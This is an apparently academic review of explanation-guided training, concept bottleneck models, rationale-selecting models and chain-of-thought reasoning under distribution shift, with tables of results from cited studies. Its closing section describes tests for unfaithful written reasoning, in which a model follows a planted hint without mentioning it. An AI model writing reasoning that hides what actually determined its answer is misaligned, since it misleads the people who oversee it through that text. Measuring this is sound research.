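If consistent explanations come from sound reasoning, training a model to give them should also improve its predictions in new domains. Researchers can test this by using explanation-guided training to change a model's explanations and then measuring its accuracy. In this kind of training, the model learns from explanations or from human judgements of what explanations should show. *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026) describes stable attributions under changing data as a core objective of such methods.

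### The training objective

Ordinary training minimises a prediction loss, which grows as predictions get further from the true labels. Explanation-guided training adds an explanation loss:

L = L_pred(f(x), y) + λ × L_exp(E(f, x, y), M).

Here f is the model, x the input, y the true label and E the explanation. M is the target for the explanation, often a mask that marks the relevant object. λ sets how much the explanation loss counts, and λ = 0 gives ordinary training. Developers usually use gradients or Grad-CAM for E, because training requires an explanation that can be differentiated with respect to the network's weights.

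Attribution losses act directly on the heat map. Dembinsky and colleagues tested two of them, scaling each map so that its values add up to 1. The first loss is the total attribution outside the object mask, so a map with 60% of its attribution on the object has a loss of 0.40. The second is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the map and the mask.

Other losses use the mask to change the training images and don't involve a heat map. One trains the network to classify a copy of the image that shows only the object. Another trains it to give every class the same probability when the object is covered.

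A network can satisfy an attribution loss and still use a shortcut. If the tumour probability levels off once the stain is dark enough, the gradient for the stain is zero on very dark slides, so a gradient-based loss does not penalise the network there for relying on it. But if the developer removes the stain from some training images, the network has to classify those images by their nuclei.

### Distributionally Robust Explanations

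The animal classifiers of Li and colleagues, which sometimes highlighted tree branches at a new camera site, were part of a test of a training method called Distributionally Robust Explanations (DRE). The method needs no human masks. It also doesn't need photographs of the same scene from two sites, which hardly ever exist. Instead, each training step makes its own comparison:

1. Take two images, x and x′, with the same label but from different training domains.
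2. Blend them in a random proportion τ.
3. Blend their heat maps in the same proportion.
4. Penalise the difference D between the heat map of the blended image and the blend of the two heat maps.

In symbols, the consistency loss is

D[E(τx + (1 − τ)x′), τE(x) + (1 − τ)E(x′)].

A second penalty, on the total size of the attributions, discourages the trivial solution of spreading credit evenly over every pixel.

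This loss can be zero even when the heat maps from two sites differ, for example if the network highlights a branch at one site, a rock at the other, and both in the blended image. The random proportions are also usually lopsided. With Li and colleagues' settings, one image makes up at least 90% of the blend in about two thirds of cases.

They held out each domain in turn for testing, on the four camera sites and on VLCS, which combines four collections of photographs of everyday objects. The table includes IRM, the method that looks for features for which the same classifier is best in every domain, and CGC, an earlier method that trains models to keep their explanations consistent when the image is transformed. Inconsistency is the loss above, measured on the held-out domain and scaled so that ordinary training scores 1.

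| Training method | Camera sites, inconsistency | Camera sites, accuracy | VLCS, inconsistency | VLCS, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.000 | 46.1% | 1.000 | 77.5% |
| IRM | 0.967 | 47.6% | 0.918 | 78.5% |
| CGC | 0.387 | 47.8% | 0.956 | 76.1% |
| DRE | 0.221 | 53.0% | 0.286 | 79.5% |

DRE had the most consistent explanations and the highest accuracy on both. It also reduced prediction error by 18.5% in a third task, estimating how built-up land is on a continent left out of training. But the other rows of the table do not show a close link between consistency and accuracy. At the camera sites, CGC's explanations were far more consistent than IRM's, yet the two methods were about equally accurate.

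The separate parts of DRE do not show a close link either. With VOC2007, one of the VLCS collections, as the test domain, the consistency loss alone raised accuracy from 74.6% to 78.1% but reduced inconsistency by only 9%. The size penalty alone made explanations far more consistent but lowered accuracy, as described earlier. Both together gave the highest accuracy, 80.2%. (The inconsistency scores in this comparison do not match those in the main results for the same test collection, so they deserve less weight than the accuracies.)

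The comparison with ordinary training is also indirect. Li and colleagues copied the accuracies for ordinary training and IRM from Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz and averaged their own results over three runs, so some of the gain could come from different training settings. A second favourable paper, *From Attribution to Action* (2025), reports higher accuracy on the same two benchmarks with a method that learns its own masks.

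### Explanation-guided adversarial training

Adversarial training shows a network images with small changes chosen to cause errors, so that it learns to resist them. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models*, combine this with explanation losses. Their objective has four parts:

L = L_class + λ_1 L_adv + λ_2 L_guide + λ_3 L_mix.

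The first part is the ordinary prediction loss. The second penalises differences in predictions and Grad-CAM maps between the original and attacked images. The third compares the map with a guide, and the fourth blends images and heat maps much as DRE does. The guide is a greyscale copy of the image, which avoids the need for human masks. This is a crude substitute, since a white wall behind a black dog counts as more important than the dog.

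The paper's headline gain of 37% is in accuracy on attacked images. To test performance on new domains, Chen and colleagues trained networks on each of the four VLCS collections in turn and tested them on the other three, giving twelve tests. Their method was more accurate than ordinary training in eleven of them, averaging 65.9% against 61.5%. A simpler method that only penalises large gradients averaged 63.6%, nearly half of that improvement, without any guide.

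They also report that their method had the best average rank of the six they compared. This ranking is unreliable because some figures for DRE and another method look like copying errors. For three pairs of collections, each method's reported accuracy is exactly the same whichever collection was used for training.

Chen and colleagues removed parts of the objective to see what each contributes, but only within each collection, so it is unclear which part helps in new domains. Another experiment gives better evidence that the guide matters. Accuracy on VOC2007 rose from 46.6% to 56.8% when they replaced the greyscale guide with a human-labelled one, and fell to 41.0% with a very noisy guide. They do not report how much results vary across random seeds, but a gain of ten points from changing only the guide is the strongest result here in favour of attribution losses.

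They also offer a theoretical argument. Suppose each image consists of an object and a background, and the label depends only on the object. If a new domain changes only the background, by an amount Δ, then

change in output ≤ g × Δ + (κ/2) × Δ²,

where g is the size of the output's gradient with respect to the background, and κ limits how fast the explanation can change as the image changes. With g = 0.02, κ = 0.01 and Δ = 5, the output can change by at most 0.225. Training that makes g and κ smaller therefore keeps predictions more stable when the background changes.

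Stable predictions are not necessarily correct, since a model that misclassified the object against the old background may do the same against the new one. The proof also treats the explanation as the gradient of the output with respect to the image, whereas the method uses Grad-CAM. More fundamentally, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the features that cause the label may be different in some domains, which breaks the assumption behind the proof. Forcing the model to keep the same attribution pattern can then bias it towards features that do not work in the new domain.

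### Stability after retraining

Consistent explanations can be useful even if they do not make predictions more accurate. Suppose a bank tells an applicant that a low income was the main reason for refusing a loan. The applicant increases their income and applies again, but the bank has since retrained its model, which now gives most weight to credit history. In *On Minimizing the Impact of Dataset Shifts on Actionable Explanations*, Meyer, Ley and colleagues (2023) studied how to use ordinary training choices, without an explanation loss, to keep explanations similar through such updates.

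One choice is weight decay, a penalty on large weights. If θ_1 and θ_2 are the weights before and after an update, Meyer and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that

‖θ_2 − θ_1‖ ≤ √(S × d / γ) + C.

S measures how sensitive the first model is to changes in its inputs, d is the distance between the old and new data, γ is the strength of the weight decay, and C is a small constant. Strong weight decay pulls both sets of weights towards zero, so they can differ less. Making γ ten times larger shrinks the first term by a factor of about 3.2. A second result shows that models with similar weights also have similar gradients.

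Meyer and colleagues trained networks to predict whether a country's life expectancy was above the global median, first on data from before 2012 and then from scratch on the full dataset. Without weight decay, the gradients of the two models differed by an average of 0.295. With strong weight decay, they differed by only 0.003, so the explanations were much more stable. The retrained models had similar test accuracies, at 93.7% and 92.5% respectively.

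But the change in gradients exaggerates the improvement, because smaller weights tend to make all gradients smaller, which also shrinks the differences between them. The share of top features that stayed at the top and kept the same sign rose only from 0.63 to 0.73. For SHAP, it rose from 0.52 to 0.67.

Meyer and colleagues recommend the strongest weight decay that does not reduce accuracy, and smooth activation functions (the functions that turn a unit's input into its output). They also recommend continuing to train the old model on the new data, where possible, instead of starting again. They tested neural networks only on tables of data, and their results for decision trees were mixed. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026) similarly found that standard training can make attributions more robust to small attacks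 without an explanation loss. If one model's explanations are more stable than another's, a tester therefore needs to check whether the models' training settings differed.

### Better predictions without better heat maps

*Saliency Is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (Viviano, Simpson and colleagues, 2021) tests the assumption that a model that generalises well will highlight the features a doctor would use. The researchers built two sets of chest X-rays. In the first, networks had to detect an enlarged heart, and 90% of the sick patients in the training data came from one of two hospitals. In the second, they had to detect pneumonia, and 90% of the cases in the training data came from one of two X-ray views, front to back or back to front. The researchers reversed these links in the test data.

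They compared several ways to use a mask of the relevant region. The simplest was to train on images with the pixels outside the mask shuffled. ActDiff shows the network both the original and the shuffled image, and penalises differences between its internal representations of them. GradMask and Ross and colleagues' Right for the Right Reasons penalise gradients outside the mask. The table gives averages over ten seeds. Overlap is the IoU between the mask and the pixels with the largest gradients.

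| Training method | Heart, AUC | Heart, overlap | Pneumonia, AUC | Pneumonia, overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Shuffled outside the mask | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| Right for the Right Reasons | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 |

With ordinary training, the pneumonia network ranked most pairs of patients in the wrong order because it relied on the X-ray view. ActDiff raised its AUC from 0.20 to 0.68 but did not improve the overlap with the doctors' boxes. GradMask improved the overlap most, but its AUC of 0.49 was no better than guessing. Viviano and colleagues found that AUC and overlap rose together in simple artificial pictures, where the shortcut was a small box in one corner, but found no such relationship in the X-rays.

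The masks may explain part of this difference. For the heart task, the mask was a circle that excluded only the edges of the picture, so overlap with it shows little about whether the network used the heart. For pneumonia, the two views also differ inside the lungs, and a network can use those differences without using anything outside the mask. Viviano and colleagues mention this limit and also warn that their samples were small and their shifts large.

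Some of the methods lowered performance when there was no shift. When neither hospital nor view predicted disease, ActDiff lowered AUC from 0.93 to 0.63 on the heart task and from 0.76 to 0.60 on pneumonia. The two gradient penalties changed AUC by no more than 0.01.

### Patches, backgrounds and colours

Dembinsky and colleagues tested whether the type of shortcut matters. Their dataset, cFMNIST, places pictures of clothing on photographs of animals and vehicles. The shortcut is either the coloured square mentioned earlier, the type of background, or a tint over the whole picture. In training, it matches the type of clothing in 50%, 80% or 95% of pictures. In the main test it is random, so with ten types of clothing it matches in 10% of pictures.

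To find out what a network relies on, they also showed it pictures with parts missing. The foreground-only test keeps the garment and replaces everything else with the dataset's average colour. The shortcut-only test keeps just the square, the background scene or the tint, and this always matches the class. They subtract the second accuracy from the first:

foreground preference = A_foreground − A_shortcut.

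Subtracting a network's score on shortcuts alone from its score on garments alone measures its preference from its behaviour, without using heat maps. A network that scores 70% on garments and 30% on shortcuts has a preference of +40 points. A network with the reverse scores has a preference of −40 points, even if its heat maps highlight the garment.

Attribution losses raised the share of attribution on the garment by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points. Losses that changed the training images raised average accuracy by up to 4.8 points. The best of them trained the network on garments alone. It worked well for squares and strongly correlated backgrounds, and also increased the preference for the foreground. It helped less with tints, because cutting out the garment does not remove its tint.

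The foreground-only test favours this loss because the network was trained on the same kind of picture, so the gain in accuracy on complete pictures is more convincing. That gain may still be somewhat too high, because the researchers chose λ by accuracy on the pictures with random shortcuts. This choice also favoured the attribution losses, so their small gains are stronger evidence that these losses help little.

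The attribution losses used plain gradients during training, and the improvements carried over to SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients. The improvements were weaker and less regular for LIME, SHAP and occlusion, which measures how the output changes when part of the image is covered. If the networks had simply begun to rely more on the garment, the improvements should have been more even across all six methods.

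### Why fidelity fell in some improved models

A network can improve while its explanations become less faithful. Dembinsky and colleagues trained a network on pictures containing a square that matched the class 95% of the time. Combining all four losses made the network more accurate when the square was random, improved its results on both behavioural tests, and moved the heat maps towards the garment. But the explanations' fidelity fell when tested by replacing pixels in order of importance.

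They interpreted this to mean that the heat maps had changed more than the network. Suppose a network first relies 80% on the square and 20% on the garment, and its heat map shows the same split. After training, the network relies on both equally, but the map attributes 90% to the garment. The network has improved and the map looks better to a person, but the map now greatly understates how much the network still relies on the square.

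This account does not explain why training on garments alone also lowered fidelity for all six explanation methods on strongly correlated backgrounds, since that training placed no constraint on the heat maps. Dembinsky and colleagues leave open whether such fidelity tests suit models trained in this way.

### How far the results conflict

Both sets of results show that this kind of training can raise accuracy in new domains, but they differ on whether better explanations are the reason. Li et al. argue that consistent explanations reduce reliance on misleading features, but they used natural domains, where nobody knew exactly which features were misleading. Viviano et al. and Dembinsky et al. created the shortcuts themselves, so they could check more directly whether models relied on them.

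DRE's score measures how explanations behave when images are blended, while the other two groups measured how well heat maps match a mask. The failure of mask-based training to improve both accuracy and heat maps therefore does not show that DRE's consistency loss must fail too. Applying DRE to cFMNIST and running the foreground-only and shortcut-only tests would give a more direct comparison. The shortcut would need to differ between some of the training domains, because a model that relies on a shortcut that works in all of them can give perfectly consistent explanations.

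The gain from human-labelled guides is harder to reconcile with the small gains from attribution losses on cFMNIST. Chen and colleagues combined the guide with adversarial training and blended images, so the guide may help only alongside other changes. Random variation between runs may also account for some of the gain.

On current evidence, explanation-guided training is worth trying when developers know of a shortcut they can separate from the relevant features. The better-supported method is to remove the shortcut from some training images.

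### Testing a model trained for its explanations

Once a model has been trained to give consistent explanations, the consistency of those explanations is weaker evidence of anything else. Dembinsky and colleagues relate this to Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it. Suppose half of a group of ordinary classifiers rely on sound features and half rely on a shortcut. If 80% of the sound classifiers and 30% of the shortcut classifiers have consistent heat maps, a classifier with consistent heat maps has a 73% chance of being sound.

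Now suppose training for consistency raises these rates to 98% and 90%, and also increases the share of sound classifiers from 50% to 60%. The training has helped, but it has made the test almost useless. Consistent heat maps raise the chance that a classifier is sound only from 60% to 62%, because nearly all classifiers now have them.

Developers can alter a model's explanations substantially while leaving its predictions almost unchanged. A tester therefore needs to find out which explanation method and which measure the developers used in training, and test the model with different ones. If the developers used gradient explanations in training, occlusion is a better check than SmoothGrad, which is also based on gradients.

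The tester should also ask for the accuracy of the same network with λ = 0, trained with the same settings and over several seeds. The developers should say which data they used to choose λ, since choosing it on the test domain inflates the measured gain. If they know which shortcut they wanted to remove, they can supply results on images that contain only the shortcut. A model that still classifies those images well still uses the shortcut, even if its heat maps look good.

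## Models that explain themselves: concepts, selected words and written reasoning

Even with explanation-guided training, a separate method produces the heat map and may misdescribe the network. Self-explaining models should leave less room for the explanation and the prediction to disagree. Some estimate concepts, some select words or image regions, and some are language models that write out their reasoning. Testers can score different things in a new domain for each type.

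### Testing the two steps of a concept model

A concept bottleneck model estimates named concepts, such as whether the nuclei are crowded, and computes the label from those estimates alone. If g is the concept step, f the label step and x the patch, the model computes

ĉ = g(x), then ŷ = f(ĉ).

A pathologist can tell whether nuclei are crowded, so a tester can check an explanation that uses this concept against true values. Testers can't check a heat map this way, because nobody knows the correct score for a single pixel.

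Suppose pathologists at the new hospital label 1,000 patches for tumour and for every concept. The tester runs the label step twice on each patch, first with the model's concepts and then with the pathologists'.

| | Right with the pathologists' concepts | Wrong with the pathologists' concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Right with the model's concepts | 700 | 20 |
| Wrong with the model's concepts | 180 | 100 |

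The model is right on 720 patches and wrong on 280. Supplying the correct concepts fixes 180 of the errors, so those come from the concept step. The other 100 remain, either because the link between concepts and tumour differs at this hospital or because the concepts leave something out. On 20 patches the model was right only because two mistakes cancelled each other out.

Suppose the model's accuracy at the old hospitals was 92% with its own concepts and 95% with the pathologists' concepts, and at the new hospital these figures are 72% and 88%. Of the 20-point fall in the model's accuracy with its own concepts, 7 points come from the label step, which fell from 95% to 88% with the pathologists' concepts. The other 13 come from the concept step, whose errors used to lower accuracy by 3 points and now lower it by 16. The hospital could reduce the larger loss by retraining the concept step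 on its own slides. The smaller loss relates to step 4 of the earlier five-step argument, which is whether the features still predict the label.

This test requires the same labelling rule in both domains. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) compares two sets of concept labels for CUB, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species. One set gives every bird of a species the same concepts, while the other describes each photograph separately. A concept bottleneck model trained on species-level labels had a concept accuracy of 0.946 against species-level labels but 0.811 against photograph-level labels. A tester who used one rule at the first hospital and the other at the second could mistake such a drop for the effect of a new stain.

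Some concept models are affected by distribution shift even before they are used at a new hospital. A post-hoc concept bottleneck converts a trained network into a concept model, and it may learn its concepts from a separate dataset. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) treats the difference between that dataset and the task's own images as covariate shift, and assumes that each concept keeps its meaning. Dictionaries of internal features have a similar weakness. In a small test network, Lim and colleagues found that a fixed dictionary's fidelity gap grew steadily with the size of the shift.

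### Leakage

*Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues, 2025) compared several concept models on the CUB bird dataset. A post-hoc concept bottleneck classified the birds almost as accurately as a plain concept bottleneck model (69.0% against 71.0%), but its concept scores had an average AUC of only 0.63, compared with 0.90 for the plain model. If the label step had used each score only as a measure of the named concept, such poor scores should have lowered accuracy much more.

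The likely reason is leakage, where concept scores carry information beyond what their names describe. Suppose a tumour model gives "crowded nuclei" a score of 0.93 on dark slides and 0.88 on pale ones. A pathologist would read both as "yes", but the step that predicts the label can use the difference to detect the stain. The explanation would then include a sound medical feature without showing that the prediction also depends on the stain.

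Some designs deliberately allow leakage because the labelled concepts may not be enough to determine the answer. A concept embedding model (CEM) represents each concept with a list of numbers instead of a single score, which leaves room for other information about the image. When Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues kept only a quarter of CUB's 112 concepts, the plain model's accuracy fell from 71.0% to 56.5%, while the CEM's fell from 76.7% to 74.4%.

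The extra information can do harm after a shift. The researchers added random black and white pixels to test images, then corrected the models' concepts a few at a time, as an expert might. With every concept corrected, the plain model was as accurate on noisy images as on clean ones, because its label step received the same input in both cases. The CEM remained significantly less accurate on noisy images. Correcting a concept changes its stated value but leaves the extra information in place, which the noise had distorted. The researchers call this leakage poisoning.

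How well the plain model recovers after someone corrects its concepts depends on the type of shift. Pixel noise doesn't change which features a species has. But if inflammation causes crowded nuclei in many patches at a new hospital, a plain model could still call those patches tumours after a pathologist had corrected every concept.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues propose a model called MixCEM, which reduces the leaked information when the model is unsure of a concept. Each concept has a fixed part c̄, the same for every image, and a part r(x) that depends on the image:

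c = c̄ + (1 − H(p)) × r(x).

Here p is the estimated probability that the concept is present, and H(p) is its entropy, which is 1 when p is 0.5 and 0 when p is 0 or 1. The image-dependent part disappears at p = 0.5, and about 53% of it remains at p = 0.9. On noisy animal pictures with only a tenth of the concepts, MixCEM's accuracy after corrections was up to about 48% better than the CEM's.

MixCEM can't block leakage on images where the model is confident but mistaken, though the researchers adjust its confidence scores to reduce this risk. It also remains very sensitive to noise when no expert steps in. On CUB with a quarter of the concepts, corrupting 5% of pixels reduced accuracy from above 74% on clean images to 29.7% for MixCEM and 24.1% for the CEM.

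The same paper gives a useful minimum standard for accuracy after an expert corrects some concepts. The model should be at least as accurate as the best classifier that sees only those corrected concepts. A tester can approximate that classifier by training a simple model on true concepts and labels. If the concept model does worse, leaked information may be harming its label step, and may have caused some of the 100 errors in the earlier table.

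Concept accuracy alone won't reveal this problem. Huang (2025), in *Concept Labels Are Not Enough*, measures whether the parts of a network that support a concept form a coherent group. On three datasets, this measure ranked models differently from both concept accuracy and task accuracy. Models with more coherent groups tended to be less sensitive to irrelevant background.

### Models that select words or image regions

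A select-then-predict model has a selector, which picks words from the whole input, and a classifier, which receives only those words. Under distribution shift, testers can measure the model's accuracy in each domain and compare its selections with the words experts mark. They can also give the classifier the experts' selections. If accuracy recovers, the selector was probably at fault. If it doesn't, the reason may be that the classifier never trained on human selections.

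Chrysostomou and Aletras's tests on reviews showed that such models can still lose a lot of accuracy in some new domains. *Unifying Invariance and Spuriousity for Graph Out-of-Distribution* (2024) describes two ways that even a genuinely relevant selection can fail.

The selected part may be sufficient for a label but not necessary, in which case new examples may not contain it. A review classifier that relies on the word "masterpiece" has nothing to select in reviews of canned soup. The part may also be necessary but not sufficient, and then other classes may contain it too. Crowded nuclei might appear in every tumour at the old hospitals but also in inflamed tissue at the new one. The heat map would then look the same as before, and a pathologist might well approve of it.

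The selector can also make the decision by itself. Suppose it learns to select a comma in every positive review and a full stop in every negative one. The classifier can then predict the label perfectly from the punctuation mark, and it uses nothing else. But the explanation omits the words that led the selector to choose that mark.

To check whether unselected words influenced the selector's choice, a tester can delete them and run the selector again. If the selection changes, the deleted words had an influence. Passing this test does not prove fidelity, because the shortened text is also unfamiliar to the selector. *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* (2026) studies this kind of inconsistency in graph neural networks, which classify things made of connected parts, such as molecules.

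Self-explaining graph networks usually select a subgraph, such as a few connected atoms, as the explanation. Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues (*How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?*, 2023) examined whether several of these networks are as faithful as their design implies. They found limitations in both the networks and the measures of fidelity, so a low fidelity score in a new domain does not necessarily mean that the explanation has become worse.

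Selecting part of the input doesn't suit every task. For example, no small part of a graph explains whether it has at least as many red nodes as blue ones. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025) adds a simple linear classifier alongside the subgraph selector to handle such comparisons. On one dataset that combined a subgraph with a comparison, fidelity improved almost tenfold in some settings. It didn't improve on a dataset where the linear classifier had nothing to contribute.

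### Written reasoning in different domains

A chain of thought is the reasoning that a language model writes before its answer. A tester can ask three separate questions about it.

| Question | How to test it | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Does the reasoning stay similar across domains? | Compare the steps for matched problems | Whether the steps are correct |
| Does the answer follow from the reasoning? | Check each step and the conclusion | Whether the model used the reasoning |
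| Does the reasoning reflect what determined the answer? | Change the input or the reasoning and see whether the answer changes | Whether the model's internal process matches the text |

Translation can be used to test whether explanations are consistent, because the same problem in two languages has the same answer. *Same Answer, Different Reasons* (2026) compared the reasoning behind such answers in 21 pairs of languages. Its overall similarity score could stay high even when the individual steps and their order differed. This happened in every pair, including closely related languages.

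The reasoning differed more between languages than between rewordings of a question in one language, which serve as the baseline for random variation. Two English passages could also differ in their steps yet score high on overall similarity, so a single score, such as the cosine similarity between numerical summaries of two passages, can overlook an omitted or added step. If the answers in both languages are correct, different reasoning is not necessarily a fault, because many problems can be solved in several valid ways.

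### Correct steps with wrong answers

*Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (Zhao, Tan and colleagues, 2025) tested how a model's written reasoning and final answer can fail to match on unfamiliar problems. The researchers trained language models from scratch on letter puzzles, so they knew exactly what the training data contained. The puzzles use two operations. One replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, wrapping around after Z, which turns APPLE into NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, which gives PPLEA. Each problem in the main test requires two operations in a row. The model writes down the result of the first operation and then the final answer.

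On combinations from training, every response was entirely correct. The table shows what happened on new ones.

| Combinations in training | Combination in the test | Reasoning correct | Answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| The other three | Move, then move | 100% | 0.01% |
| The other three | Replace, then replace | 100% | 0.01% |
| Replace, then move | Move, then replace | 0% | 100% |
| Move, then replace | Replace, then move | 0% | 100% |

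The models seem to have applied the most similar combination of steps from their training. Replacing the letters twice should turn APPLE into NCCYR and then back into APPLE. A model that instead replaces the letters and then moves them, as in training, gets the first step, NCCYR, right but gives CCYRN as its final answer.

A model can also reach the right answer through wrong reasoning, because the two operations give the same result in either order. Replacing the letters of APPLE and then moving them gives NCCYR and then CCYRN. Moving them first gives PPLEA and then CCYRN. When asked to move first, a model trained only on replacing first writes NCCYR instead of PPLEA as its intermediate step, but still answers CCYRN.

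Similarity scores can hide such failures. When the models had to combine known operations in a new way, only 0.01% of their full responses were completely correct, yet the responses had an average BLEU score of 0.69. BLEU measures overlap in short sequences of words, and identical texts score 1.

The models also failed when the strings were one letter longer or shorter than in training, and often added or removed letters to match the training length. However, fine-tuning quickly repaired the failures, even when only about 15 in 100,000 examples showed the new combination.

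Goedecke, in *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, objects to drawing broad conclusions from these puzzles. He points out that the model had only about 600,000 parameters and didn't reason in natural language. The task also left the model no room to notice a mistake and try another approach, as larger reasoning models often do. The paper claimed that models don't really reason, but it didn't compare them with people, who also struggle with unfamiliar problems.

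Goedecke's objection about size is now somewhat weaker, because he was discussing an early version of the paper. A later version reports similar trends in newly trained models with up to 3 billion parameters and in two existing models, with 8 and 14 billion, after fine-tuning. His other objections to the task still apply, because the larger models solve the same kind of puzzle. The comparison with people affects whether "mirage" is the right word, but it doesn't change what the table shows, which is that a model's reasoning and its answer can disagree.

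Two operations also allow only four ordered pairs. Training on at most three of them does little to make a model learn the operations separately instead of memorising the pairs. Training on hundreds of combinations could produce a different result.

Zhao and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the expected loss on new problems:

test loss ≤ training loss + 2BΔ + a term for sampling error.

B is the largest possible loss, and Δ is the distance between the training and test distributions on a scale from 0 to 1. For problems that never occur in training, Δ is 1. The limit is then at least 2B, so it rules out no possible loss. The theorem is consistent with failure on new problems but doesn't predict it.

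### When familiar steps are enough

Written steps can also help a model solve problems unlike any in its training data. *On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought* (2026) gives the example of 7 × 26 for a model trained only on addition, products of single digits and multiplication by 10. The model can split the problem into steps of the kinds it was trained on: 7 × 2 = 14, 14 × 10 = 140, 7 × 6 = 42 and 140 + 42 = 182.

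Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026), in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, prove a limit for this situation. If a chain has T steps and the model writes k tokens (words or parts of words) at each one, then

loss on the final answer ≤ (B × k / ln 2) × (loss at step 1 + … + loss at step T).

The factor in front doesn't grow with the number of steps, although the sum usually does. Similarly, if each of 20 steps has a 0.5% chance of error, at most 10% of chains contain an error.

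The result requires the individual steps to come from the training distribution. If they don't, the limit gains an extra term for each step, measuring how much the step's loss could differ between the two distributions. Each intermediate result must also contain everything needed for the next step. Liang and colleagues report experiments in which models trained on short chains could solve longer ones, and keeping track of the current state was crucial.

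These results are consistent with those of Zhao and colleagues. In the letter puzzles, the model's input still included the full request when it took the second step. A request for "move, then move" never occurred in training, so even a familiar operation appeared in an unfamiliar context. A tester who wants to know whether reasoning will carry over to a new domain can therefore test single steps there, in the form the model will receive them, before testing whole problems.

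### When other models reach the same answer

Checking every step is slow, and a domain may have no experts available to do it. An alternative is to give one model's reasoning to other models and see whether they reach the same answer. Pal, Bau and Singh (2026), in *Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?*, tested this with five open models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. The main task, with 100 examples, was to calculate a clinical value from a patient note. They replaced each model's own reasoning with text from another model, after a separate language model had removed any explicit statement of the answer from that text.

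Shared reasoning raised agreement between pairs of models from 25% to as much as 66%. Accuracy improved much less, from an average of 32% when models used their own reasoning to at most 40% when they used shared reasoning. Two models can't agree on the right answer more often than they are right, so when agreement was 66%, they must have agreed on a wrong answer at least 26% of the time.

Reasoning from a weak model could also mislead a stronger one. The 20-billion-parameter GPT-OSS was right 43% of the time with its own reasoning, but only 24% with reasoning from the smallest model.

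Models that read the same text can all make the same mistake, like classifiers that share a shortcut. If the text uses the wrong formula, they may all apply it correctly and get the same wrong result. Their agreement shows that the reasoning is clear enough to follow.

Pal and colleagues saw the same separation when they trained two small models further with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. The table shows how other models performed when given the reasoning from each of the two.

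| Model that wrote the reasoning | Agreement before | Agreement after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.25 | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.44 |

For the first model, agreement more than tripled but accuracy didn't improve. People may not notice when agreement improves without accuracy. When 15 researchers in computer science or healthcare rated reasoning from four setups, their ratings followed agreement more closely than accuracy, though four setups are too few to establish a trend.

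Successful transfer can also have other causes. *Reasoning that Travels* (2026) gave models increasingly long portions of another model's reasoning. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, models that had to answer immediately succeeded largely because the text contained the answer. When they could continue reasoning, even partial text helped, so the text also gave useful guidance. In other cases, the receiving model may have been able to solve the problem without help. A tester should therefore remove stated answers and compare the results with those of a model that receives no reasoning.

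The language of written reasoning also affects how well it transfers. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025), swapping in reasoning from languages with little training data lowered accuracy on questions in well-covered languages, while the reverse swap could raise accuracy. The answers therefore depended on the reasoning text, but not equally on every part, since removing its beginning or middle generally had a smaller effect.

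### Does the text reflect what determined the answer?

Written reasoning can be correct and lead to the right answer without describing how the model reached it. Researchers usually test for this by making a change and seeing how it affects the output. In one test, they add a hint such as "the suggested answer is A" and check whether the model changes its answer without mentioning the hint. In another, they insert a mistake into the written reasoning. If they change the reasoning to say that 1 × 2 × 3 = 8 and the model still answers 6, they count the reasoning as unfaithful.

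Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, argue that such tests measure self-consistency, which is whether a model's outputs fit together, rather than fidelity. In their view, self-consistency is necessary for fidelity but not sufficient, because one process inside the model could produce the answer while a different one produces a matching explanation. Only examining the model's internal workings could show whether this had happened.

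A model that ignores a mistake inserted into its written reasoning, such as 1 × 2 × 3 = 8, may have worked out the answer from the question. Parcalabescu and Frank note that where reasoning barely improves accuracy, inserting mistakes can't distinguish reliance on the question from reliance on the reasoning. They ran existing tests on 11 open language models and five tasks, and the tests gave different results for the same models and data.

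Their own measure, CC-SHAP, uses SHAP to compare how much each input word influences the answer with how much it influences the explanation. Suppose a medical question contains a blood test result, the patient's age and a user's guess. In that order, their shares of influence are (0.2, 0.1, 0.7) for the answer and (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) for the explanation. The cosine similarity between the two is only 0.43, because the guess has the most influence on the answer while the blood test has the most influence on the explanation.

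CC-SHAP gives a continuous score and doesn't need specially altered inputs. Parcalabescu and Frank still call it a measure of self-consistency, though one closer to the model's workings. The score is also noisy, because an input of 20 words or word parts has more than a million possible subsets and the method samples only 41 of them. A tester who compares scores between domains therefore needs to know how much the score varies by chance in each one. A lower score in the new domain is a reason to investigate, but an unchanged score doesn't establish that the reasoning is faithful there.

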